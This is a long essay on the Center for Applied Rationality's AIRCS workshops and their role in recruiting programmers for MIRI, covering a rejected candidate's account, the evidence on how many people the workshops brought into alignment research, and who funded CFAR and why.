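Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach, handled the intake for AIRCS, taught there, and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineering jobs. The fullest account of the process is *AIRCS Workshop*, a LessWrong post by Arthur, a candidate Shlegeris turned down. Arthur had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory (the mathematics of abstract machines).

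In February 2019 Eliezer Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post in which Shlegeris urged all effective altruists who were software engineers and could imagine wanting to work at MIRI to apply. Arthur was not quite an effective altruist or a software engineer, but he applied anyway. He first took an online quiz, which he found extremely easy. A MIRI researcher then called him twice, for an hour each time.

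In the first call, Arthur said he wasn't convinced that MIRI's work was important. MIRI raised money by persuading people that it was, so its staff had a reason to be persuasive whether or not they were right. The best argument he could see for its importance was that the founders had believed in it when it was far from clear that anyone would pay them. He assumed saying this would end his application, but the researcher did not seem to mind. The second call was technical and included a short programming exercise.

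MIRI then invited Arthur to AIRCS and set him a programming task to complete in 14 hours over two days. It paid him for the task, and he earned more in two hours than a French doctoral student did in a day. Arthur could not see why MIRI would invite him before it knew how he had done. Shlegeris explained in a reply to *AIRCS Workshop* that he had thought Arthur very likely to do well on the task, which he did, but had been unsure how much Arthur knew about AI safety. Shlegeris's best guess was that Arthur would not be a good fit immediately, but he thought Arthur was a really smart programmer and that the trip seemed worth the risk.

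At the workshop, staff could watch how candidates reasoned about AI. In one 70-minute session, Shlegeris presented a rough comparison of the computing done by living brains and by machines, which suggested that today's supercomputers should be able to simulate a person. He then asked the guests what was wrong with it. Arthur raised a modest objection, that one would also have to simulate the brains' surroundings. He actually thought the whole argument made no sense, because programs do not work by default and somebody has to make them work. He didn't say so, partly because he didn't think he could put it briefly and partly because he doubted it would help him get the job.

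Arthur was more open about his other doubt. He would accept that a hundred researchers should spend their careers on AI risk if there were even a 2% chance of AI destroying all life within a century, and he kept asking staff why they thought the chance was that high. One replied that AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away from general intelligence. In a conversation just after the double crux class, Arthur worked out that he differed from most of the staff mainly in being much more pessimistic about research. He didn't expect that companies would pay for decades of basic science or that universities could. Double crux is supposed to uncover differences like this, although he wasn't sure the class had helped.

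Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told Arthur that MIRI did not want to go further for now. Shlegeris later confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter by convincing him that his original guess was right, and said he hoped Arthur would keep in touch. If the workshop had gone the other way, MIRI might have made Arthur an offer then.

Arthur suspected that MIRI had rejected him because he was unconvinced and said so. A member of MIRI's staff had told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. Shlegeris said the reason was insufficient background. The two reasons are hard to tell apart when the people judging a candidate believe that anyone who understands the risks will be alarmed by them. An employer may reasonably prefer people who believe in the work, but if it hires only those who find the argument convincing, its staff will all agree with the argument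 whether it is good or bad, and outsiders cannot treat their agreement as evidence. MIRI did not apply this filter strictly, since it flew a declared sceptic to California.

Some guests came purely out of curiosity, or to find out why effective altruists talked so much about AI. Anna Salamon replied to Arthur that some people went straight from AIRCS to MIRI, while others came back several times over months or years as they got to know the field. Some took safety jobs elsewhere, and some realised that the work did not suit them. She considered all of these good outcomes. Edward Kmett, well known among functional programmers, was already working with MIRI and had been to eight or ten of the workshops. He went partly to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked on people like himself, because he did not want to give his own community the wrong impression of MIRI.

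### Circling with the people who might hire you

About a quarter of the content of AIRCS was Circling, in which a group sits together and people try to say what they are noticing and feeling at that moment, including how they are reacting to each other. They may also talk about the conversation itself. Guests at Arthur's workshop circled in small groups on the first two days and all together on the third. One guest asked why they were doing it when they had only four days and were supposed to be discussing AI.

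Arthur found it very awkward to talk about his feelings in front of people who were considering him for an internship. The rationality classes were difficult for a similar reason. They asked guests to work on a problem from their own lives, and one of Arthur's biggest was that he needed a salary. The instructor helping him with it might later be asked whether MIRI should hire him. On the last day he filled in a feedback form about the workshop, which for him was part of a job interview, without yet knowing the result.

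During a trip to the beach he finally told Shlegeris how hard this was. He said it would be easier if he already had an answer, even a no, then quickly added that he was not asking for one. He did want to know, but thought that asking would lower his chances. The workshop was meant to encourage frankness, but it had given him a reason to hold back from Shlegeris, the person he most needed to talk to.

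Shlegeris agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. He tried to be open with applicants and thought he had warned them about this. Arthur said he might have forgotten the warning. Several people corrected other details of Arthur's account, and he was alarmed at how much he had got wrong about four days. Shlegeris also thought "being asked to be as honest as possible" was a poor description of Circling. These corrections do not affect Arthur's main complaint, which was about how it felt to be there. One commenter who knew the Bay Area events thought the problem affected Arthur somewhat more than it did the typical guest. Arthur said he had appreciated going.

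In 2025 a former staff member described the same tension from the staff's point of view. The workshops were part of an extended interview in which staff and guests assessed each other, and guests picked up some of the culture of MIRI and the rationalists. The staff were also trying to help guests with philosophical confusions and inner conflicts, by the guests' own standards. It could feel callous to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a staff meeting, to reject them.

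The staff discussed this at the time, and the former staff member thought that on the whole they had handled it well. Most guests had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and those who didn't have a good experience mostly felt that they had wasted their time. The former staff member knew of no case in which the staff had exploited or mistreated anyone at AIRCS, but asked to hear of any. This testimony is useful because the former staff member was present when the staff made decisions. But a guest who still hoped to work at MIRI had good reason not to complain to its staff, as Arthur's conversation on the beach shows.

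The same person said that the recruiting was extremely explicit and that the website mentioned it. MIRI's page for the workshops, as updated in 2023, gives their goal as providing a place for discussion and introducing some thinking tools. It does not mention jobs, though an earlier version may have. People who came through MIRI's hiring process knew about the recruiting, as did anyone who read CFAR's December 2019 progress report, which described AIRCS as designed to recruit and train programmers. A functional programmer who had seen only the later wording might have expected something more like a free seminar.

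### "About 60%"

In October 2021, during an online argument prompted by former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor's account of her time there, someone guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and 40% something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, with an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but was no longer true. MIRI had given up the research that CFAR had mostly been helping it recruit for.

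Another participant complained that her correction was useless and, even if unintentionally, misleading. CFAR had run hardly any public programmes for almost two years, so it was no longer much of a source of hires. People wanted to know about the years when it was running public programmes, and she had accepted the figure for those years.

Nobody said what the 60% was a percentage of, but CFAR's progress report allows a rough check. In 2018 and 2019 CFAR gave about a third of its staff time to AIRCS, and AIRCS and the summer fellows programme together produced about half of its workshop output. Since both programmes also supplied other safety organisations, MIRI's share by this measure was somewhat under half. Judged by Salamon's intentions, the share was higher. She wrote in 2021 that in practice she had been trying to help MIRI recruit, and mostly not trying to develop an art of human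 rationality, though she had done some of that. Other staff might have answered differently. In a 2019 question-and-answer session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, the staff offered to explain why they did a lot of recruiting and education for alignment research and "wouldn't be happy doing only that".

In a former employee's fuller account, most of CFAR's effort and most of its classes from 2015 to 2018 had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI. The exceptions were special programmes such as the summer fellowship, and staff also looked out for people at ordinary workshops who might suit MIRI. After that, AIRCS shifted the balance towards recruiting.

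Salamon also looked for promising people informally, which a count of programmes would miss. In *What's going on at CFAR?* she recalls that the participants she found "coolest", and most worth inviting back, were likely donors and organisers, and people with ability in mathematics or computer science who also thought in "MIRI-ish ways". She paid less attention to people who were good at making things or had ways of doing research that CFAR lacked, because she was too tired to see or care much about what they might have taught her. She thinks that she and other leaders passed these tastes on to the alumni, who became narrower too.

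Salamon was writing five years after the workshops stopped, while raising money for a new version that was supposed to be different, so she had some reason to exaggerate the contrast. But she was also describing her own faults. If she is right, a biologist at an ordinary workshop in 2018 could have taken the same classes as a programmer and received less of her interest, without being told why. Salamon says she generally told participants when an aim such as recruiting for AI safety affected how she dealt with them. That would have helped the programmer, but the biologist would not have had that conversation and so would not have learned the reason from it.

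### Shared people, separate offices

Some readers in 2021 could not see how CFAR could recruit for MIRI and still be, as several people insisted, a very different organisation. The best case for the difference came from someone who had worked for about three years at each and who readily listed the connections. The two organisations had a common origin and had worked side by side for years, and Salamon worked for both. Most of MIRI's staff had been to a CFAR workshop, and most had had at least one session in which CFAR's staff helped them with their problems.

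But according to this argument, she was not typical, and the average CFAR employee did not often deal with the average MIRI employee. The two organisations had different rules about secrecy, expected different things of their staff, and cooperated when it suited them, without a shared plan. Attending a CFAR workshop would not teach someone what MIRI was like.

A MIRI employee thought this went too far, arguing that the shared lunch table alone was almost enough to make it true that the two staffs met frequently, and that MIRI had tried Circling at a research retreat more than once. The first person replied that this was only slightly better evidence than both organisations eating food at their retreats. They added that most MIRI staff were almost never at the lunch table, and that there had been no shared table during two of their own years at CFAR.

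The differences between CFAR and MIRI matter a good deal to anyone judging what it was like to work at either place. Taylor's experience of MIRI, for instance, is poor evidence about CFAR. They matter much less to a workshop guest, because one organisation can recruit for another with an entirely different culture. For a guest, the important connection was through the few people who worked for both, among whom Salamon was unusually central. In 2019 she was closely involved in CFAR's strategy, sat on MIRI's board, helped to run AIRCS and assisted with MIRI's hiring. The two organisations were separate, but their shared leaders directly connected CFAR's teaching to MIRI's need for staff.

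In its 2019 progress report, CFAR acknowledged to donors that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and said that anyone who thought that research had little value should lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly.

### The jobs disappear

A year later, MIRI announced in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it had made less concrete progress than expected on the research begun in 2017 and was scaling it back. The newsletter quoted the judgement of Nate Soares, the executive director, that the research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They were looking for other plans. MIRI continued its work on agent foundations, but that work had never been the main reason it needed so many engineers.

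AIRCS had already stopped by then, with its last workshops held in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic. Salamon said in 2021 that AIRCS had not resumed once people were vaccinated, more because MIRI's research programmes had ended than because of the virus. She and probably some of her colleagues still wanted to run something similar but less about MIRI, if other groups would pay the expenses or lend researchers. She no longer saw recruiting for MIRI as a workable way for CFAR to do good, and was spending her time trying to understand the world instead of running ordinary workshops on a large scale.

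MIRI left some applicants waiting. One applied to be a software engineer on 26 February 2020, hoping to become a researcher eventually, and took the online quiz the following week. According to *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did.

MIRI then moved further from the work that AIRCS had supplied people for. In 2024 MIRI announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. It still supported some technical research, but an organisation focused mainly on persuading governments and the public has much less use for a steady supply of functional programmers.

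## 2017 to 2020: what the counts of recruits show

In its progress report to donors at the end of 2019, CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and two university groups, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It said that 38 of them had attended a workshop of some kind, and that workshops seemed to have had a "non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of their careers.

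A donor can learn very little from the figure of 38, because most of MIRI's staff had been to a workshop and CFAR did not say how many of them went before MIRI hired them. The figure of 15 is more useful, but a workshop can play a real part in someone's decision even if they would have ended up in the same place without it.

### Three people out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people attend a workshop and 10 of them later work on alignment, but 7 of those 10 would have done so anyway. The workshop has added 3 researchers, but a count of alumni working on alignment would show 10.

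The figure of seven is a guess, because nobody can observe how many of the ten would have entered the field anyway, and the result depends heavily on it. The workshop added one person if nine would have entered anyway, but five if only five would have. It may also have put somebody off. If one of the other 90 guests would have become a researcher but disliked the people and went into banking, the true gain falls from three to two, and a list of successful alumni would not show that loss.

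The workshop could still have helped the seven. If four of them started six months sooner than they otherwise would have, the field would gain two years of research. Three added researchers who each stayed for ten years would give it thirty. If the workshop also made all seven 10% more productive for ten years, the field would gain the equivalent of another seven years.

Getting more researchers, getting them earlier and getting better ones are different benefits, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Nothing so far suggests that the three added people do better research than others in the field, or even that their research is good. Salamon's argument for the 2016 mission was mainly about better researchers, but most of CFAR's evidence was about careers.

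### What alumni thought would have happened

In January, CFAR (2017) published case studies in which alumni guessed what they would have done without CFAR. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended them as "MIRI researcher origin stories". A LessWrong user called Unnamed posted a link to them, and the only commenter was "updating very slightly" towards thinking that CFAR had a large impact.

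Some recruits put numbers on their guesses about CFAR's effect. Patrick LaVictoire, a research fellow at MIRI, thought CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, though he did not expect to be well calibrated on such a question. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's research agenda on machine learning, had been planning to work at Google. She thought she would probably have joined MIRI eventually without CFAR, with a 10 to 50% chance that she would not have. A count of recruits would include both of them, but by their own estimates CFAR added 0.3 of a researcher in his case and 0.1 to 0.5 in hers, which is less than one researcher in total.

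Scott Garrabrant is mostly an example of a researcher who joined MIRI earlier than he otherwise would have. He had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a graduate student. At the 2015 summer programme, he decided to finish his doctorate in five months and join MIRI straight away. He guessed that he would otherwise most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken a university post instead. He went on to do most of the work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Nate Soares considered it MIRI's most important result in five years. If Garrabrant's guess is right, CFAR probably brought the result forward by some months.

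The most persuasive story is Benya Fallenstein's. MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time, but the idea felt impossible to her and she could not say why. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, using goal factoring among other techniques. She worked out what felt so bad about leaving her doctorate, saw that she could fix it, and joined. The technique seems to have removed an obstacle that months of wanting the job had not. Soares said that without her he would have become involved at least a couple of years later, so it may have indirectly brought him in sooner too. But goal factoring helped her choose the job, which doesn't mean it helped her do the work.

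A few people did describe effects on the research itself. Taylor thought CFAR and its alumni had made her 15 to 20% more productive. When she was stuck, she would ask herself something like why she thought a result was possible at all, and pay attention to whatever came to mind. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, credited CFAR with teaching him to examine how he did research. He had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute, but the summer programme convinced him that he did not have to wait for permission. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists him among that year's research hires.

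Soares estimated the effect on MIRI as a whole at 5 to 10% of its research output. MIRI had six research fellows, so this would equal roughly a third to three fifths of an extra fellow. The figure is believable for a group that had learned to argue more productively, which was the example he gave. But Soares liked the colleagues he was judging and approved of the training, and nobody compared the work of those who had attended with that of those who had not.

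CFAR could also claim some credit for organisations. Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were alumni. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, went to an early workshop in 2011, moved to Boston, and spent time with rationalists she had met there. In 2013 several of them set up a shared house called Citadel, where she met two other founders, Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community FLI would probably not have existed in its actual form, and that there might have been no AI safety conference in January 2015. Another resident guessed that without CFAR there would have been no Citadel in 2013. CFAR's credit depends on both guesses. But Tallinn and Tegmark had worked together on a conference in 2011 and already wanted to do something about existential risk, and Krakovna thought that some of the founders would most likely have started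 another project.

All four members of the team at Arbital, a start-up building a website for discussing complicated subjects, were CFAR alumni. One thought he would otherwise have had an ordinary software job and given away a tenth of his income. Another credited CFAR's programmes with a third of her progress towards being able to do important work, and the surrounding Bay Area community with the rest. Neither was an alignment researcher, so how much they added to AI safety depended on how the website, which was still very new, turned out.

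CFAR chose all these people because they were doing work it admired. The case studies are good evidence that a workshop can change a career, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### 159 out of 894

In December, CFAR (2017) published an impact report to estimate how often it had helped alumni move to higher-impact paths. The staff had surveyed all alumni in May 2016 and again, in more detail, in June 2017. They read each person's answers to judge whether the person was now on a high-impact path, whether it was much better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They counted anyone who met all three conditions as having an "increase in expected impact". The threshold for donors was giving $5,000 to effective charities or planning to give 5% of their income.

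Of 894 alumni, 159 (18%) qualified. The largest group, 32 people, had given money. Another 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but had neither a job in the field nor a record of relevant work. Fifteen had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it, and 13 had worked for CFAR or its summer programmes for teenagers. Most of the 159 would not count as working alignment researchers produced by CFAR.

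The total could be too low, because about half the alumni did not reply and a quarter of those who did gave too little information to judge. It could also be too high, because the people deciding whether CFAR had played a significant role worked for CFAR.

People who had been involved with effective altruism or the rationalist community before their first workshop were more than twice as likely to qualify as people who had not (32% against 14%). The workshops may have helped them more, or they may already have been heading for this kind of work. The staff acknowledged that they could not tell which, and the same doubt affects their comparison of programmes. They rated the size of each person's increase and found that the average increase per place was about 3.3 times as large on the special AI programmes as at ordinary workshops. But someone who gives up three weeks for a course on AI safety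 is probably more interested in the subject to begin with.

The comparison mattered for fundraising. In *We're on the cusp of being able to maybe buy a permanent venue*, a discussion on the EA Forum, someone from CFAR argued that the good CFAR did was almost proportional to the number of free programmes it could offer, because these could concentrate on AI. That would be true if each new programme attracted guests as promising as the last, but if CFAR had invited the most promising people first, each additional programme would do less good.

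The staff learned more from interviews. In July 2017 they approached 29 of their highest-impact alumni, choosing people CFAR could plausibly have influenced. They asked each one what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. This wording was clever because people like to please an interviewer, and the pleasant answer here was that they would be doing valuable work regardless. The staff also asked what else had influenced each person's path.

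Two of the 29 did not reply or did not want a profile. After twenty-minute conversations with the other 27, the staff concluded that CFAR had not made much difference for five of them, nearly a fifth, although its influence had seemed plausible beforehand. The staff did not have such conversations with most of the 159.

That left 22 people. The staff estimated CFAR's share of the responsibility for each person's increase, from 0 to 100%, but did not publish the percentages because the profiles contained private information. They reported that 13 of the 22 had increases worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organisation. For 12 of the 22, the staff were mainly counting work they expected the person to do later.

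Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major interest. The staff had also marked out most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. This suggests that CFAR seldom turned newcomers to the subject into researchers, and more often helped people who were already close to the field to enter it, or to enter it sooner. Fallenstein, for example, had collaborated with MIRI before her workshop but might never have joined without the workshop.

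CFAR listed the weaknesses of its method. One was that an alumnus might have left valuable work for something less valuable because of CFAR, and nobody would have thought to interview them. Another was that the staff found it hard to assess whether the September 2016 workshop for machine learning researchers had made them think more carefully about the effects of AI, as intended. The staff wrote that they could trace a change of job fairly easily, but not an increase in the skill that CFAR had reorganised itself to teach.

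### The staff's answers in 2019

AIRCS had about 250 places between early 2018 and the end of 2019. Twelve of its graduates took jobs or internships in technical safety research, six of them at MIRI, and CFAR thought the workshops had played a causal role in nine of the twelve cases. Three of the twelve later left, two because they were interns. The staff expected more graduates to take such positions, since earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to have an effect. They admitted that neither they nor the participants were very good at judging what would have happened without the workshops.

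Salamon did not like people describing AIRCS as a way of causing career changes. In CFAR's public question session that December, she said its main purpose was to help people become "more oriented and capable" in thinking about AI risk. She said that people who start to take the subject seriously may, for example, wonder whether they are allowed to spend money on themselves, or sit on a beach with friends and find the conversation meaningless. Someone who gets past this will certainly live better, and will probably work better too. Helping people do so is a reasonable aim, but a count of hires is a poor measure of it.

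In the same session, Ben Pace, who had been to many CFAR events and found them valuable, said he suspected that many guests would have nothing to add to the community's shared knowledge five years later, because they were not trying to think in a way that others could check and build on. Salamon answered that a good number of AI safety scientists did produce knowledge of that kind and gave CFAR some credit for it. Another participant said that without CFAR's mentorship training and conversations with Michael Smith, he probably would not have begun a series of essays on the mind as a collection of agents. Those essays are better evidence than a job title, since anyone can read them and judge their quality.

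Salamon also said that the summer programme had produced some excellent research staff, but that most of CFAR's least stable participants had come out of it too. None of CFAR's totals reflect this drawback. CFAR planned to replace the programme with several shorter workshops.

### Where outsiders placed CFAR

Open Philanthropy came closest to providing an independent check when it surveyed people working on long-term risks, or interested in doing so, between September and November 2020. It invited 242 people whose careers it and its advisers thought especially valuable, and 217 replied. Rose (2021) reported in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working on one.

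Respondents described what had most increased the good they expected to do, and also rated 34 organisations, authors and meeting places. The leaders included the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, local effective altruism groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rose placed CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. All three did as well as the leaders on some measures and worse on others.

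When respondents could name any four influences, from a parent to a university course, fewer than 16 named CFAR. The answers were so varied that this still placed CFAR fourth among the organisations, writings, groups and individuals ranked. This is a good result for an organisation that taught a few hundred people a year. CFAR also shared the credit for AIRCS and the summer programme equally with MIRI, as Salamon had recommended.

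The timing probably helped CFAR. Rose thought most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, when CFAR was running many workshops. Open Philanthropy also helped fund CFAR, and CFAR's leaders and others commented on the questionnaire, so the check was not wholly independent. Rose also warned that nearly all the answers were success stories, because anyone the community had driven away completely would not have been on the list. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for rationalist organisations than for others, though there were exceptions.

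People's memories of what influenced them were also rather inconsistent. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named an organisation or piece of writing as one of their most important influences, but picked a different one instead when given a list. CFAR's own surveys relied on the same kind of recall.

Even with these doubts, the survey is strong evidence that CFAR had some effect on who works on long-term risks. It is much weaker evidence that CFAR increased the number of researchers, because respondents could credit CFAR just as highly for a quicker start or a useful habit as for a new career. Many respondents also did no alignment research and worked instead on policy, biological risks or community building.

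### Drawing lots

CFAR could have used a lottery instead of guessing. Staff would have admitted the obvious choices, rejected the obviously unsuitable, and drawn lots for the remaining places among applicants they could hardly tell apart. Three or four years later, someone would have looked up the winners and losers of the draw in staff lists and published papers, which would have avoided relying on alumni to answer surveys. The difference in how many had entered the field would be the workshop's effect, and their entry dates would show whether it had brought anyone in sooner.

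Random assignment would have been difficult because it requires so many people. In the earlier example, 10% of attendees enter the field and 7% would have done so anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, CFAR would have needed about 1,350 people in each group. It had taken more than five years to accumulate 894 alumni. At that pace, it would have had to fill every place by lottery for about eight years, and for far longer if it used the lottery only for borderline applicants.

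AIRCS was a better candidate for a randomized trial. If its workshops were decisive in nine of the twelve cases, about 5% of guests entered the field and only about 1% would have done so without it. That difference is large relative to how few people enter the field, so a trial would need only about 350 people in each group to detect it. With around 135 places a year, AIRCS could have admitted its group in a little over two and a half years if it had drawn lots for every place, but it ran for about two. Careers would have needed another three or four years to develop, so the results would have come around 2024, long after MIRI had given up the research it was hiring for.

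A smaller trial might still have ruled out very large effects. But a lottery among borderline applicants would have left out the people CFAR cared about most. The staff thought that some alumni had more than a hundred times as much impact as others, and they had usually spotted the best ones on arrival. To learn what the workshops did for people like Garrabrant, CFAR would have had to turn some of them away at random, which would have been hard for an organisation that believed humanity's survival might depend on them.

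Testing whether the workshop made people better researchers would have needed a separate trial. Experts could not just compare the two lottery groups' later papers, because the workshop would have changed who wrote them. If it persuaded three weaker researchers to enter the field, the average quality would fall even if everyone else improved. Only a blind comparison among people already doing alignment research would avoid this. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, a lot to expect from a short course, would take about 126 researchers, nearly twice as many as CFAR counted in 2019 across all five groups on its list.

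## 2012 to 2024: who paid for CFAR and why

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, written in December 2025, Salamon says that donors concerned about AI risk supplied "a large majority" of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020. She says they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or to a lesser extent for other AI safety groups, or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. She gives no figures, and she was explaining why a new CFAR that did not recruit would need a different sort of donor. But she had dealt with the earlier donors herself, and she had little to gain by telling new donors that earlier ones had paid for recruitment.

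### The main grants

Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* gives the dates and sums of the larger grants up to early 2020:

| Date | Funder | Sum | Purpose or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $111,757 | A workshop for 45 promising AI students |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, the summer programme for teenagers, over two years |
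| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | Workshops, better management and a European version of SPARC, over two years |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | The European summer programme |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC and related activities |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support over two years |
| April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $150,000 | Support during a shortfall |
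| August and November 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $260,000 | Two grants, of $110,000 and $150,000 |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | A final grant, enough for about a year |

Open Philanthropy's six grants total $3,614,000, consistent with the figure of over $3.5 million by June 2022 on the EA Forum. About 37% of that money went to summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers, including $120,000 for the European pilot in the July 2016 grant. CFAR's largest funder therefore paid for more than workshops that might supply AI safety groups with staff.

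CFAR also raised substantial sums from its winter appeals. The 2017 appeal brought in $759,829, slightly above its target. In February 2018, CFAR announced that it had acquired a permanent venue. The 2019 appeal raised only $225,552, just over the basic target of $200,000 but far short of the $650,000 the staff had hoped for.

The FLI grant came from an organisation founded largely by CFAR alumni. Universities also get money from their graduates, but people who remember a workshop fondly, and whose careers it helped, are less detached than outsiders when judging whether to fund the next one.

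### What Open Philanthropy thought it was buying

Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a million dollars in July 2016, even though it described CFAR's management and operations in its account of the grant as "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It made the grant because it shared CFAR's values, thought CFAR had already attracted some talented people to important causes, and believed that a lack of money was partly to blame for the weaknesses. No other donor seemed likely to pay for improvements on this scale.

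CFAR planned to spend $720,000 of the $1,035,000 grant on what it called organisational improvements, including higher salaries, an executive assistant, someone to run operations and outside accountants. Senior staff would also spend less time selling workshop places. Another $100,000 was for scholarships, enough for about 25 people at the full price of $3,900.

Open Philanthropy gave three examples of CFAR's success: the founding of FLI, the MIRI recruits from the 2015 summer programme, and Wave, a start-up that cut the fees on money people send to relatives abroad. Wave's founder described CFAR as influential in the company's success. Wave had nothing to do with AI, but Open Philanthropy counted careers in science and business among the possible benefits of the workshops.

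When the funder decided to make the grant, it guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. While the grant was running, it finished an evaluation of MIRI and lowered that estimate substantially, though it was still very unsure. Nothing about CFAR had changed, but a donor who paid CFAR to find staff for MIRI was also relying on MIRI's research being valuable.

Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly bring in people without experience in AI or machine learning. It wanted more people with that experience, and was highly uncertain how much good people without it would do.

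The funder said that before renewing the grant it would want to know how many alumni had changed their plans because of CFAR and which changes mattered most, whether the summer programme had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR. It did not ask whether participants' reasoning had improved, although it described the workshops as a way of helping them avoid biases and make better decisions.

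CFAR published its impact report on alumni careers in December 2017. The next month, Open Philanthropy renewed its general support with another $1,000,000 over two years and reported that CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement. Open Philanthropy planned to judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's careers.

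These terms help explain why CFAR collected so much more evidence about jobs than about reasoning. A workshop that made ten AI safety researchers much better at their existing jobs would have fulfilled CFAR's 2016 mission, but it would have added no one to a list of people who had changed careers. The funder's choice was still reasonable, because a grant-maker has to decide on renewal within a couple of years and job changes were easier to trace than improvements in reasoning.

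In February 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a $375,000 "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operating costs. It did not explain why it was ending its support. The decision came several months before Open Philanthropy's survey ranked CFAR fairly high among influences on people working on long-term risks, so the survey cannot have been the reason. Open Philanthropy continued to fund a programme linked to CFAR, giving another $700,000 for SPARC in 2022.

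### A small circle of funders

CFAR did not hold a fundraiser in 2018, after a misconduct case in the community, and by the spring of 2019 it was short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, gave it $150,000. Oliver Habryka, the main investigator for the grant, wrote that this would get CFAR through the next few months without major cuts. The fund recommended another $150,000 in August, but a private donor gave CFAR that amount first and the fund withdrew its recommendation.

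The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future, became a more important funder after the ordinary workshops stopped. According to the EA Forum's page, it had given CFAR over $1.6 million by June 2022. It gave only $260,000 of that in 2019, so most of the rest probably came later. Some of the money may have been for other projects that used CFAR's legal status.

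Many of these funders also supported MIRI, which received grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI paid CFAR to run the summer programme and covered the direct costs of AIRCS, so people who gave to MIRI because they feared advanced AI were indirectly helping to pay for CFAR's workshops.

Funders and recipients overlapped too. Habryka ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the group behind LessWrong, which received its own donations through CFAR. In its appeal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, Lightcone says that it and the Survival and Flourishing Fund built the process that distributed more than $80 million in donations over five years. The fund also supported both Lightcone and CFAR. In a field this small, a knowledgeable grant-maker with no ties to either would have been hard to find. But because of the overlap, agreement among several donors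 about CFAR's value is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

### Why people paid $3,900

Guests' fees were CFAR's other main source of income. A workshop with 25 guests paying the full $3,900 brought in $97,500 before scholarships and refunds. Salamon recalls that a significant part of the revenue came from effective altruists who had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good. Some may also have thought CFAR was an effective altruist organisation worth supporting. They objected less to the price because they saw it as spending on the cause rather than on themselves.

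The $3,900 workshop fee could easily look worthwhile. For someone who intends to give away $10,000 a year for thirty years, the workshop would justify its fee by making those donations just 1.3% more effective. Someone who hopes to help prevent human extinction might accept a far smaller improvement.

However, nobody could notice a 1.3% improvement in the effect of their donations. A guest who came to stop putting off her tax return could tell within a year whether the workshop had worked, but one who wanted to become a better altruist largely had to trust the instructors. Salamon says that instructors in those years broadly presented themselves as people who knew things and could pass them on, which was part of what made them seem worth paying. Fees are normally a useful check on a teacher because dissatisfied customers stop coming, but they work less well when customers cannot see what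 they have bought. CFAR offered refunds, but these helped only guests who could tell that the workshop had disappointed them.

CFAR did not always charge participants. AIRCS was free, and so were four workshops that CFAR ran in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, when funding for such events was still plentiful.

### Lightcone and the hotel

CFAR's accounts had grown much larger by 2023. ProPublica, which publishes American nonprofits' financial records, lists revenue of $9.09 million that year, assets of $28 million and liabilities of $23.6 million. Most of this probably had little to do with rationality workshops, because CFAR was also Lightcone's fiscal sponsor.

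Fiscal sponsorship lets a project raise money without becoming a charity. Donors give to an existing charity, which legally receives the money and passes it on or spends it for the project. The project's leaders may make all the practical decisions, but the sponsor can still be held responsible for the money. Lightcone ran LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. In November 2022 it completed the purchase of the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel in Berkeley, which it turned into a conference campus called Lighthaven. Quillette (2024) reported Habryka as saying that CFAR was the sole member, in effect the only owner, of the company that owned the property.

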